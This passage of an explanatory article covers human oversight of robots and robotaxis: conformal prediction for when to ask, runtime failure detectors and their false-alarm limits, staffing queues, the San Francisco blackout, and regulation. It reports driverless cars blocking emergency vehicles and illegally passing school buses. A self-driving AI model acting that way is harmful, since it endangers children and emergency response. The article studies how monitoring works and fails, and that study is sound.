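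Several follow-up papers try to reduce the number of questions. *LBAP* (2024) adds a feasibility check to the language model's scores, so that impossible actions are less likely to pass the cut-off. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further so that fewer options pass, with the same chance of keeping the right one. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction at a lower level of control, where a policy proposes several movements and a model that handles images and text evaluates which of them suit the task.

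An independent test, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), gave less encouraging results. It has 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version, whereas KnowNo's own collection had 170, mostly for scenes with three or four objects. Three conformal methods, including KnowNo and the one from *LBAP*, performed poorly on the new set. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a language model's probabilities are likely a poor measure of its uncertainty. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so current models may well do better.

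Their instructions also distinguish ambiguities the robot should ask about from those it shouldn't. If someone wants coffee in "a mug" and there is a ceramic one and a glass one, the robot should ask, because only that person can decide. It shouldn't ask which appliance toasts bread. Questions about safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave, fall in between, because people will forgive an obvious question if a wrong guess could start a fire. The asking rule leads to the same decisions, provided that *c* includes the irritation of an obvious question and *L* includes the harm from a fire.

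Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that AI agents that answer questions about their surroundings failed to recognise ambiguous or incomplete questions. Larger models, different prompts and further training brought only superficial gains, because the models relied on the wording and not on what the cameras showed. An instruction such as "Put the torn carton on the side table" has clear wording but is ambiguous if there are two torn cartons in the trailer.

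### Where the guarantee stops

KnowNo's 85% applies only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. If all 400 were one supplier's brown cartons and the next trailer holds crates wrapped in film, the figure can't be relied on, and the change may not show in the scores. Recalibrating is fairly quick, but somebody has to notice that it is necessary. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label the data for single-step tasks, and four hours for 400 cases with several steps.

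A robot's own actions can also create unfamiliar cases, because each action changes what its cameras see next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption that cases are similar is less plausible for such sequences. Calibrating on whole sequences accounts for the links between steps, but it doesn't solve the problem of a new kind of trailer.

The right action must also be on the list. Option E covers actions that the model leaves out. If E passes the cut-off and is correct, the operator supplies the missing action. E helps much less when the scene description is wrong. If the software lists a torn carton as sound, for example, the model may give "belt" nearly all the probability. Ren and colleagues assume that the description is accurate, and name this assumption as the main limitation of their work.

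KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) points out that KnowNo therefore does nothing to make its questions easy to answer. At 67 questions per 100 kitchen tasks, a person who got 5% of the answers wrong could spoil about three more tasks.

Even when all of this holds, 85% is only an average. Suppose nine cartons in ten are sound, and the right option survives for 90% of the sound ones but only 40% of the torn ones. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so the method meets its target while failing on most of the torn cartons, where it is needed. Designers could calibrate separately on torn cartons if they had enough of them. The rank in the formula can't be higher than the number of cases, so an error target of 15% needs at least six cases, a target of 1% needs 99, and a target of one in 10,000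 needs 9,999, which is more labelled examples of a rare and dangerous mistake than most warehouses will have.

The calibration cases may be unrepresentative by chance. If the 400 were a little too easy, the cut-off would be too high, and the right option might survive only 83% of the time. Ren and colleagues guard against this by calibrating to a stricter target, chosen so that 99 out of 100 possible sets of calibration cases would reach the 85%. With 400 cases, this means using roughly the 357th smallest nonconformity score instead of the 341st, so more options survive and the robot asks more questions.

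### Detecting failure during the movement

KnowNo runs before the arm moves, so it can't react if the suction cup then slips. A *runtime failure detector* monitors the policy while it moves the robot and raises an alarm when the attempt seems to be going wrong. The robot can then stop, back up or ask for help.

Failures are hard to collect because they vary so much. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated task in which a single policy had to put a square on a peg. In different runs, it dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up. The paper's detector, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs. It uses features of the camera images and the robot's own position, and some versions also use the movements the policy has planned. From these it calculates one number for how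 unusual the situation is compared with the successful runs.

Conformal prediction again sets the threshold, using scores from additional successful runs. The threshold changes during the task because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be a bad sign while the arm is travelling. Designers choose a false-alarm rate. As long as conditions stay the same, the method guarantees that no more than that share of successful runs will trigger an alarm, but it gives no guarantee about missed failures.

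Xu and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that a detector flags and the share of successes that it doesn't flag. Tossing a coin would score 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. These figures are a little high because they use whichever way of calculating the score worked best in each setting, whereas a company would have to choose one in advance.

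False alarms became a serious problem when conditions changed. In one task, the researchers crumpled the towel before the robot started and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In the other, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most versions of the detector performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen won't have any such runs. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

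*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model, which are the numbers the model computes just before it produces a movement. On one simulated benchmark, features from failed runs of quite different tasks clustered together in what *SAFE* calls a "failure zone". A small network learns to recognise such patterns from successful and failed runs, and it adds less than a millisecond to each step.

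Vision-language-action models succeed at 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones, so a detector has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. *SAFE* measures this as the chance that a failed run looks more suspicious to the detector than a successful one, where 50% is equal to guessing. In simulation, the better version averaged 78% on new tasks. On a real arm, with three of 13 tasks held back for testing, no detector got above 64% on the new ones. Designers had calibrated the limit on false alarms on familiar tasks, and new tasks produced more false alarms than it allowed on three of the five benchmarks.

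Such tests can easily make a detector look better than it is. In one simulator, runs ended as soon as the robot succeeded, but failed runs continued until time ran out, so a detector that only counted seconds would have looked perfect. *SAFE* avoids this by evaluating all runs of a task at the same length.

Different signals also detect different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that take little compute. One works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements, and the other works better when the robot keeps repeating the same attempt. Neither was reliable across all tasks by itself. Researchers have started to apply detectors to medical robots too. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold from successful runs, much as FAIL-Detect does.

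### An alarm in time to help

An alarm is of little use if it sounds after the robot has dropped a carton. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that researchers seldom compare the time of each alarm with the time the failure began. Many datasets only record whether a whole run failed. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels every moment, and counts a failure as beginning when the robot stops making meaningful progress.

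Podolinsky and colleagues' own detector, VLA-TuG, learns from the moments before a failure and ignores those after it. They reason that a detector trained on dropped objects learns to recognise an object that has already fallen, when it needs to recognise one that is about to fall. On new tasks, this improved early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier detector they trained for comparison. VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. They use this prediction to correct the policy automatically, but it could also help an operator decide where to look first.

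Unlike earlier detectors, VLA-TuG limits missed failures as well as false alarms. On familiar tasks, both limits held every time the method certified a threshold. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for the earlier detectors. This is a large improvement, but the limit still failed in at least 14% of cases, so it is a weak guarantee on new tasks.

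How early the alarm must sound depends on who responds to it. Suppose it sounds two seconds before a carton slips off the suction cup. Given the video delay and her reaction time, the operator will probably respond too late, so the arm should pause by itself and then ask for help. A lower threshold would make the alarm sound earlier, but more of the runs that succeed would also set it off.

Slow calculations also leave less time to respond to a warning. STAC, an earlier detector, compares 256 predicted movements at each step. This took 1.45 seconds in Xu and colleagues' test, while FAIL-Detect took about 0.04 seconds. In nearly all of their simulated tasks, STAC's alarms came after the average successful run would have finished.

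### Reviewing everything or only what a detector flags

A detector could also select which proposals go to an operator for approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and the operator catches 80% of the wrong actions she reviews. If she reviews all 1,000, she misses 4 on average. If she reviews only the 100 that a detector flags, including 18 of the wrong ones, she misses 3.6 on average and the other 2 go ahead without review, for a total of 5.6.

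| | Review everything | Review flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong actions she never sees | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong actions she sees but misses | 4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 4 | 5.6 |
| Total cost, at 1 per review and 200 per wrong action | 1,800 | 1,220 |

Selective review saves 900 reviews but lets through 1.6 more mistakes than full review. To let through no more mistakes than full review, the reviewer would have to catch 16 of the 18 flagged mistakes, or about 89%. She might manage it if the lighter workload kept her more alert. But 82 of the 100 flagged actions are fine, and so many false alarms could make her careless.

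With the costs from the start of this section, selective review is clearly better even at a catch rate of 80%. This follows from the asking rule. Only 2 of the 900 unflagged actions are wrong, so *p* is about 0.0022, and a review would reduce it to about 0.0004. Multiplying the difference by 200 gives 0.36, which is less than the cost of one review. Reviewing everything becomes worthwhile only when a wrong action costs more than about 560 reviews. A wrong surgical cut could easily cost that much, but a mistake with most cartons would not.

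The hypothetical detector, however, is much better than the published ones. It flags 90% of the wrong actions and passes nearly 92% of the right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 91%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation, although Xu and colleagues scored whole runs, not single actions. If both of the hypothetical detector's figures were 76%, it would flag about 250 actions and miss 4.8 of the 20 wrong ones. Those 4.8 would go ahead even if the reviewer made no mistakes on the flagged actions, whereas she would miss only 4 by reviewing everything at her usual 80% catch rate. At that same rate, reviewing only the flagged actions would let 7.8 wrong ones go ahead, and the total cost would be about 1,820, slightly more than for reviewing everything.

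A company therefore needs to measure how many wrong actions its detector misses, which it can't learn from the flagged actions. It could have the operator review a random sample of the unflagged ones. But if 2 of the 900 unflagged actions are wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 21% of the time, so the company would need many such samples for a reliable estimate.

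## How many robots one person can help

A robot's question causes more disruption when the operator is already busy with another robot, so a company with a large fleet has to decide how many people should answer questions and what each robot should do while it waits. Driverless cars are the largest documented case, since thousands of them already share a small remote staff.

### How a driverless car gets an answer

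According to Waymo's letter to Markey, when a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and software assigns the request to a free agent certified for that kind of question. The agent may only have to check whether the car is empty or clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent does not watch the car before the request arrives, and afterwards returns to a pool to take the next request, which can come from any car in the fleet.

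The car can reject a remote agent's suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car also keeps trying to resolve the problem itself while it waits for an answer. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that they may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed. Many requests are therefore precautions by cars that aren't stuck.

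Of the seven companies Markey questioned, only Tesla lets remote staff drive. The table compares four of the others.

| Company | What staff may do | One-way latency | If no help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | The car drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | The car pulls over |
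| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not disclosed |

May Mobility uses something close to an approval gate. The vehicle proposes an action outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, such as an unusual route, and a person approves it. The vehicle then checks the choice again and can adjust, delay or reject it. The company's software also blocks expired commands so that the vehicle doesn't act on an old approval. Motional's staff similarly approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another.

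When a car is stopped and waiting for advice, whether someone is free to read its request matters far more than an extra tenth of a second of latency.

### Fan-out

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, called *fan-out*. It uses two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again:

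*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If a robot can work for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, fan-out is 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21. After the operator helps one robot, it runs for ten minutes, which gives her time to help 20 others before it needs help again.

This works only if the robots take turns perfectly, but sometimes two will need help at once and sometimes none will. If working time and help time both vary randomly around their averages (engineers usually assume an exponential distribution), a robot in a group of 21 waits about 95 seconds for the operator. It therefore works for 600 of every 725 seconds, so about 17 of the 21 robots are working at any moment, compared with 20 if they took turns.

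With 11 robots, the average wait falls to about 23 seconds. So 21 is an upper limit, and the number a company should choose depends on how long its robots can wait. A carton arm with an empty gripper can stand still for 95 seconds without doing any harm, but a car can't safely stop for that long in the middle of a junction.

Fan-out is also easy to overestimate if only the task itself is timed. If the operator needs 15 seconds to work out what the camera is showing before starting a 30-second task, the interaction time is 45 seconds, and fan-out falls to about 14. Neglect time also varies with conditions. A car that goes an hour without help in a quiet suburb may need it every few minutes outside a stadium after a match.

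### Sharing the questions among several people

A pool of people handles randomly bunched requests much better than one person does. Suppose 100 robots send a total of 5 requests a minute, each request takes 30 seconds on average, and four people answer them. The requests amount to 2.5 people's work, so each person is busy 62.5% of the time.

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how often callers to a telephone exchange would find every line busy, and the same mathematics gives the chance that a robot has to wait. If *a* is the amount of work and *c* is the number of people,

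*chance of waiting = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B)*

*where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)*

Here *B* is 4.34 and the other terms add up to 9.23, so the chance of waiting is 4.34 ÷ 13.57, or 32%. The mean wait, counting the requests that don't wait at all, is

*chance of waiting × time per request ÷ (c − a)*

which is 0.32 × 30 ÷ 1.5, or about 6 seconds. One person more or less makes a big difference:

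| People answering | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 42 s |
| 4 | 32% | 6 s |
| 5 | 13% | 2 s |

Two people could answer only 4 requests a minute, so the queue would keep growing.

If each of the four people had 25 robots of her own instead, 62.5% of requests would wait, and the mean wait would be 50 seconds. One person might have three robots waiting while another had nothing to do. This is a good reason for Waymo to send its agents back to a common pool after every request.

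### When every robot asks at once

Suppose a power cut triples the requests to 15 a minute. Four people together can answer 8, so the backlog at first grows by 7 a minute. At that rate, 70 robots would be waiting after ten minutes, and the last in line would wait almost nine minutes for help.

The queue grows more slowly as more robots wait, because a waiting robot sends no new requests. Once about 47 robots have stopped, the other 53 send only 8 requests a minute, which four people can just handle. About 43 robots are waiting while the other four get help, and a new request takes more than five minutes to reach a person. Because the queue has levelled off, a manager who looked only at the queue might think the situation was under control, even though nearly half the fleet was standing still. Even after requests returned to their normal rate, clearing the backlog would take about ten minutes.

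The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently, any person can answer any request, people answer in order of arrival, and robots wait until they get an answer. Driverless cars violate all of these assumptions. Some cars resolve their own questions before anyone answers, which shortens the queue. The queue can also grow because a person who is free may not hold the right certificate to answer a request. A stopped car may block another car, so one unanswered request can cause a second. The event that produces more requests may also make each one harder to answer. If each request took 60 seconds, the four people could answer only 4 a minute, and the backlog would at first grow by 11 a minute.

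Keeping up with 15 half-minute requests a minute would take at least eight people, twice the usual staff. A company can keep extra people on standby or reduce the number of robots. With 50 robots on the road instead of 100, the same event would produce 7.5 requests a minute, just within the capacity of four people. Zoox's letter to Markey describes both measures. The company monitors how busy its staff are, and if necessary it brings in more people, transfers sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. A company has to withdraw cars early, since withdrawing one that is already stuck doesn't help much.

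### Why 70 agents for 3,000 cars does not measure autonomy

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives one of the few public staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing.

Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* takes the ratio of remote operators to cars as support for Waymo's claim that its software controls the cars the vast majority of the time. A commentary republished by Human Progress goes further and concludes that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input. The ratio does support Waymo's claim about control, because 70 people can't drive a fleet that covers over four million miles a week, but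 it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars ask for help.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 10.6 seconds for every mile driven. If they were always busy and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer one request every 2.8 miles, or around 3.5 per ride at Waymo's rate of about 400,000 rides a week. If they were nearly always idle, the cars might make only a few requests a day. Knowing that 70 agents are on duty is therefore not enough to estimate how often the cars request help.

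The number of cars per agent depends on how long the company is willing to let cars wait for help, as well as on how well the cars drive. Dismissing half the agents would double the ratio without improving the driving. Hiring more people to handle emergencies would lower it and make the fleet look less autonomous. Cars parked at a depot also count the same as cars in traffic.

Waymo's fleet has grown by about half since February. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* repeats the figure of about 70 agents from a hearing in March. Dividing the November fleet by the March staff gives 64 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may never have operated at that ratio. The company says that requests per mile have fallen and that its staffing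 will change accordingly.

To show how much its cars depend on people, the company would have to publish the number of requests per mile, the share of requests that an agent answered before the car resolved them itself, and the share of answers that changed what the car did. Even these figures would need careful interpretation, because a company could reduce requests by making its cars less cautious.

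### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that this is the safest choice. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion.

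Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives part of the timeline, based on the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m. Waymo said its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie told Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that all reported locations were clear. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), tow-truck operators said they had been moving Waymos for hours before service resumed on Sunday.

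The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during a December power outage. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Wang's version is more plausible because Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city, so some probably stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

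Part of the problem during the blackout was Waymo's rule for when its cars should ask a person for confirmation. A confirmation that takes a few seconds on an ordinary day could leave a car waiting several minutes in a blocked junction. The cars needed a higher threshold for asking, but the rule dated from Waymo's early deployment, when the fleet was smaller.

A shortage of staff probably does not explain the whole backlog. Seventy agents, the number Waymo gave two months later, could answer 8,400 half-minute requests in an hour. At that rate, one confirmation request at each of the 7,000 signals would have taken them 50 minutes. The agents also had to help cars in other cities, and the requests would have come in bursts. Still, the arithmetic suggests that requests took far longer than usual, that only some agents could handle them, or that the software distributed them badly.

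In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Smith suspected the last of these. He writes that driverless-car companies often have inadequate systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays spiral. Some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If the third car in a line asks for help first, answering it first achieves nothing, because the car at the front has to move before the others can.

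Smith also considered two other explanations, that the wireless link had failed or that the cars had rejected everything the agents suggested. CBS News reported that the mobile network went down and that cars lost contact with their base, which supports the first explanation. Waymo blames the volume of requests. More agents would help with an overload but not with a dead network. Waymo could settle the question with a record of when each car requested help, when an agent answered and whether the link was working. But when a state commission asked in January about the number of stalled cars and the timeline, Waymo declined to provide further information, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

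The blackout also exposed a weakness in the fallback states that companies describe. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback for a single car on an ordinary street, but it's much harder when the streets are jammed and dozens of cars need a space at once. Engineers call a fallback state a *minimal risk condition*, and Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He says a car that waits for help by stopping in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3 of the standard's scale of driving automation, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car handles its own fallback.

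### Who should have acted sooner

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of robotaxis might block the roads.

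The queue example supports his point about timing. Withdrawing half of the 100 robots before the power cut would have kept requests within the capacity of four people, but withdrawing them half an hour later would mostly have meant rescuing robots that had already stopped. Waymo was still taking passengers two hours before it paused service. Even after a pause, the cars have to drive back to a depot or find somewhere to park, and they may pass more dark signals on the way.

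Koopman's distinction between management and software is less convincing. The company decided how many agents to employ, but software controlled when cars asked for help and probably which agent got each request. A car that crossed a dark junction correctly without asking would not have needed an agent.

Waymo's main remedy follows this reasoning. The company now tells its whole fleet about a regional outage. Wang reports that Waymo's director of product management said cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". SFCTA adds that Waymo has created a system to rank urgent problems and given the people who answer its emergency line more training. Removing an unnecessary question costs less than hiring enough people to answer it. But it also removes a check from thousands of similar decisions, so if the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, many cars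 may make the same mistake.

One such difficulty arises when police officers direct traffic, as they did at some junctions during the blackout. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its cars might not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo said it had completed the software update on 6 November. Cars at a dark junction may need to do more than take turns, but the recall does not mean that the outage remedy failed.

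Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew a different lesson at the March hearing. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. He argued that less human involvement would make the service safer. He has a point about pulling over, because a car should never need permission to get out of the way. But Waymo says its cars can already do this, and some still stopped in junctions, so relaxing the connection rule would not necessarily have moved them.

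A group of robotaxis stopped for a different reason on 4 July 2026. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it, and human drivers were stuck behind them as far back as the Presidio. Waymo blamed extreme congestion after the fireworks. The power-cut update could not have helped, because the power was on. A company can remove the causes of mass requests one at a time, but it also needs a general plan for any situation in which many cars stop together.

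Until companies have such plans, other people do the work. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management testified that police officers and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. One city employee who called Waymo during the blackout spent nearly an hour on hold. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked to be able to move its cars and that it did not want this to become the normal method. An estimate of how many cars one agent can help should include the hours firefighters spend on cars the agent doesn't help.

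### What companies disclose

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, and several gave reasons. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility argued that companies count sessions differently, so comparing their figures could mislead people. This objection has some merit, because a request that the car resolves by itself is very different from one that leaves it stuck. Regulators could address this by defining what companies must count.

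Motional disclosed that about 90% of its requests in 2022 were for help with unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6% by March 2026. It attributes the drop to cars that can now change lanes and avoid obstacles better. These are shares of all requests, so the total number may or may not have fallen.

Markey also asked for the average and worst-case time between a car's request and when a person begins to help. Waymo gave the network latency and said that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Long waits on a night like 20 December may barely change that average. If a million requests took 5 seconds each and 1,600 took ten minutes, the average would rise only to about 6 seconds. The longest waits during the busiest hour would be much more informative.

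A report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey emphasises network latency and criticises Waymo for employing agents in the Philippines, which no other company does. The extra tenth of a second is a weak argument against using these agents, because a two-minute stoppage lasts 480 times as long as Waymo's overseas latency of 250 ms. The report's concern about driving licences is stronger. About half of Waymo's agents hold a Philippine licence and not an American one, and an agent who advises a car needs to know the local rules. In one case, a Waymo car passed a school bus on an agent's wrong advice. Waymo says it trains overseas agents on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States.

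At the March hearing after the blackout, Waymo also refused to tell San Francisco officials how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, or when it would be able to respond faster. Two weeks earlier, it had published its worldwide number of agents and vehicles, but officials planning for an earthquake need to know how many people could help the cars in their city.

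### Rules on remote staff in California, Germany and China

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Zoox is a partial exception because the federal exemption for its unusual vehicles expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting. After the Fourth of July jams, Lurie asked California for statewide standards on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

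California requires companies that test driverless vehicles to train their remote operators, under section 227.38(f) of its Department of Motor Vehicles' rules. Zoox says its training follows this section. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, added duties for emergencies that took effect in July 2026. Companies must provide a telephone line for emergency services and a voice link in each vehicle that lets them reach a remote person. If officials send an electronic notice closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. These duties address emergency services' waits on the phone more directly than cars' waits for remote help, since neither the training rule nor AB 1777 sets a number of staff per vehicle or a maximum wait for a car's request.

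Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, defines a remote role called technical supervision for driverless cars. It sets no fixed number of cars per supervisor, so a company has to work out how many one person can handle. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. She decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, and she must also be able to switch off the driving system. If she specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must refuse it and move to a minimal risk condition.

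China's 2023 trial guidelines, issued by the Ministry of Transport, allow fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff if the city government agrees and there is at least one person for every three vehicles. According to a Human Progress commentary, the requirement has since loosened. At one person for every three vehicles, Waymo's February fleet would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

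In the example with 100 robots, that ratio would mean 34 people, who could answer 68 half-minute requests a minute. They could easily handle the 15 a minute from the power cut, but on an ordinary day each would be busy only about 7% of the time. An inspector can easily check a ratio, but it does not ensure that the staff are qualified, that the link works or that the software sends them urgent requests first. A limit on waiting time would cover more of this and let a company reduce its staff as its cars improve, provided that the limit also applies when a whole district loses power.

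## How well people catch a robot's mistakes

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

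This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus when the agent answered, and another followed the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt.

The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the error. Network latency probably did not cause it either, because the car and the bus were both stationary. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or how long the agent took to answer.

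### Whether the car could have rejected the answer

Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and all of them said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. The claim is probably sound for some kinds of advice but weak for others.

In Waymo's example of the cyclist, the car could detect the danger without the agent's help. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a car can check guidance only against its own estimate of reality. In Austin, the car asked for the information it would have needed to reject the answer. If the lane ahead was clear, as it may well have been, a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

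Bayes' rule shows how little a veto can do here. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 60%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to

*0.6 × 0.02 ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) = 0.03*

The car would still have rated active signals as more likely than not only if its initial estimate had been above 98%, and with an estimate that high it would hardly have sent a query.

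However, the car should sometimes wait even when a "No" is probably right. If illegally passing a bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for it to leave, the car should wait whenever the chance of active signals is above 0.1%. After one "No", the chance is still 3%. A second "No" from someone whose errors were unrelated to the first agent's would lower it to about 0.06%. So a sensible rule would let a "Yes" take effect immediately and require more evidence for a "No", especially since the bus will usually leave soon anyway.

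### What the investigators have found so far

The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and had not determined a probable cause by the autumn. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* says the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027 at the soonest. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says it could take up to 24 months, and notes that the NTSB can only make recommendations, which companies and regulators are free to ignore.

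NHTSA, the regulator, which can seek a recall, had been looking into Waymo's behaviour around school buses since October 2025. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites a letter from the Austin school district. The district had documented 19 illegal passes and wanted Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. According to CBS News, the district said Waymo refused.

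In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before a person wrongly told the car in Austin that the signals were off. That car seems to have failed for a different reason, since it waited for the person's answer before driving on.

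In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The Straits Times reported that the query was still open on 20 November. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. If several of them involved wrong answers from agents, correcting the car's driving software would not be enough.

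Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. Waymo says its record is better than that of human drivers. Settling this would require counting how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus and how often each passes one.

### Watching for a long time

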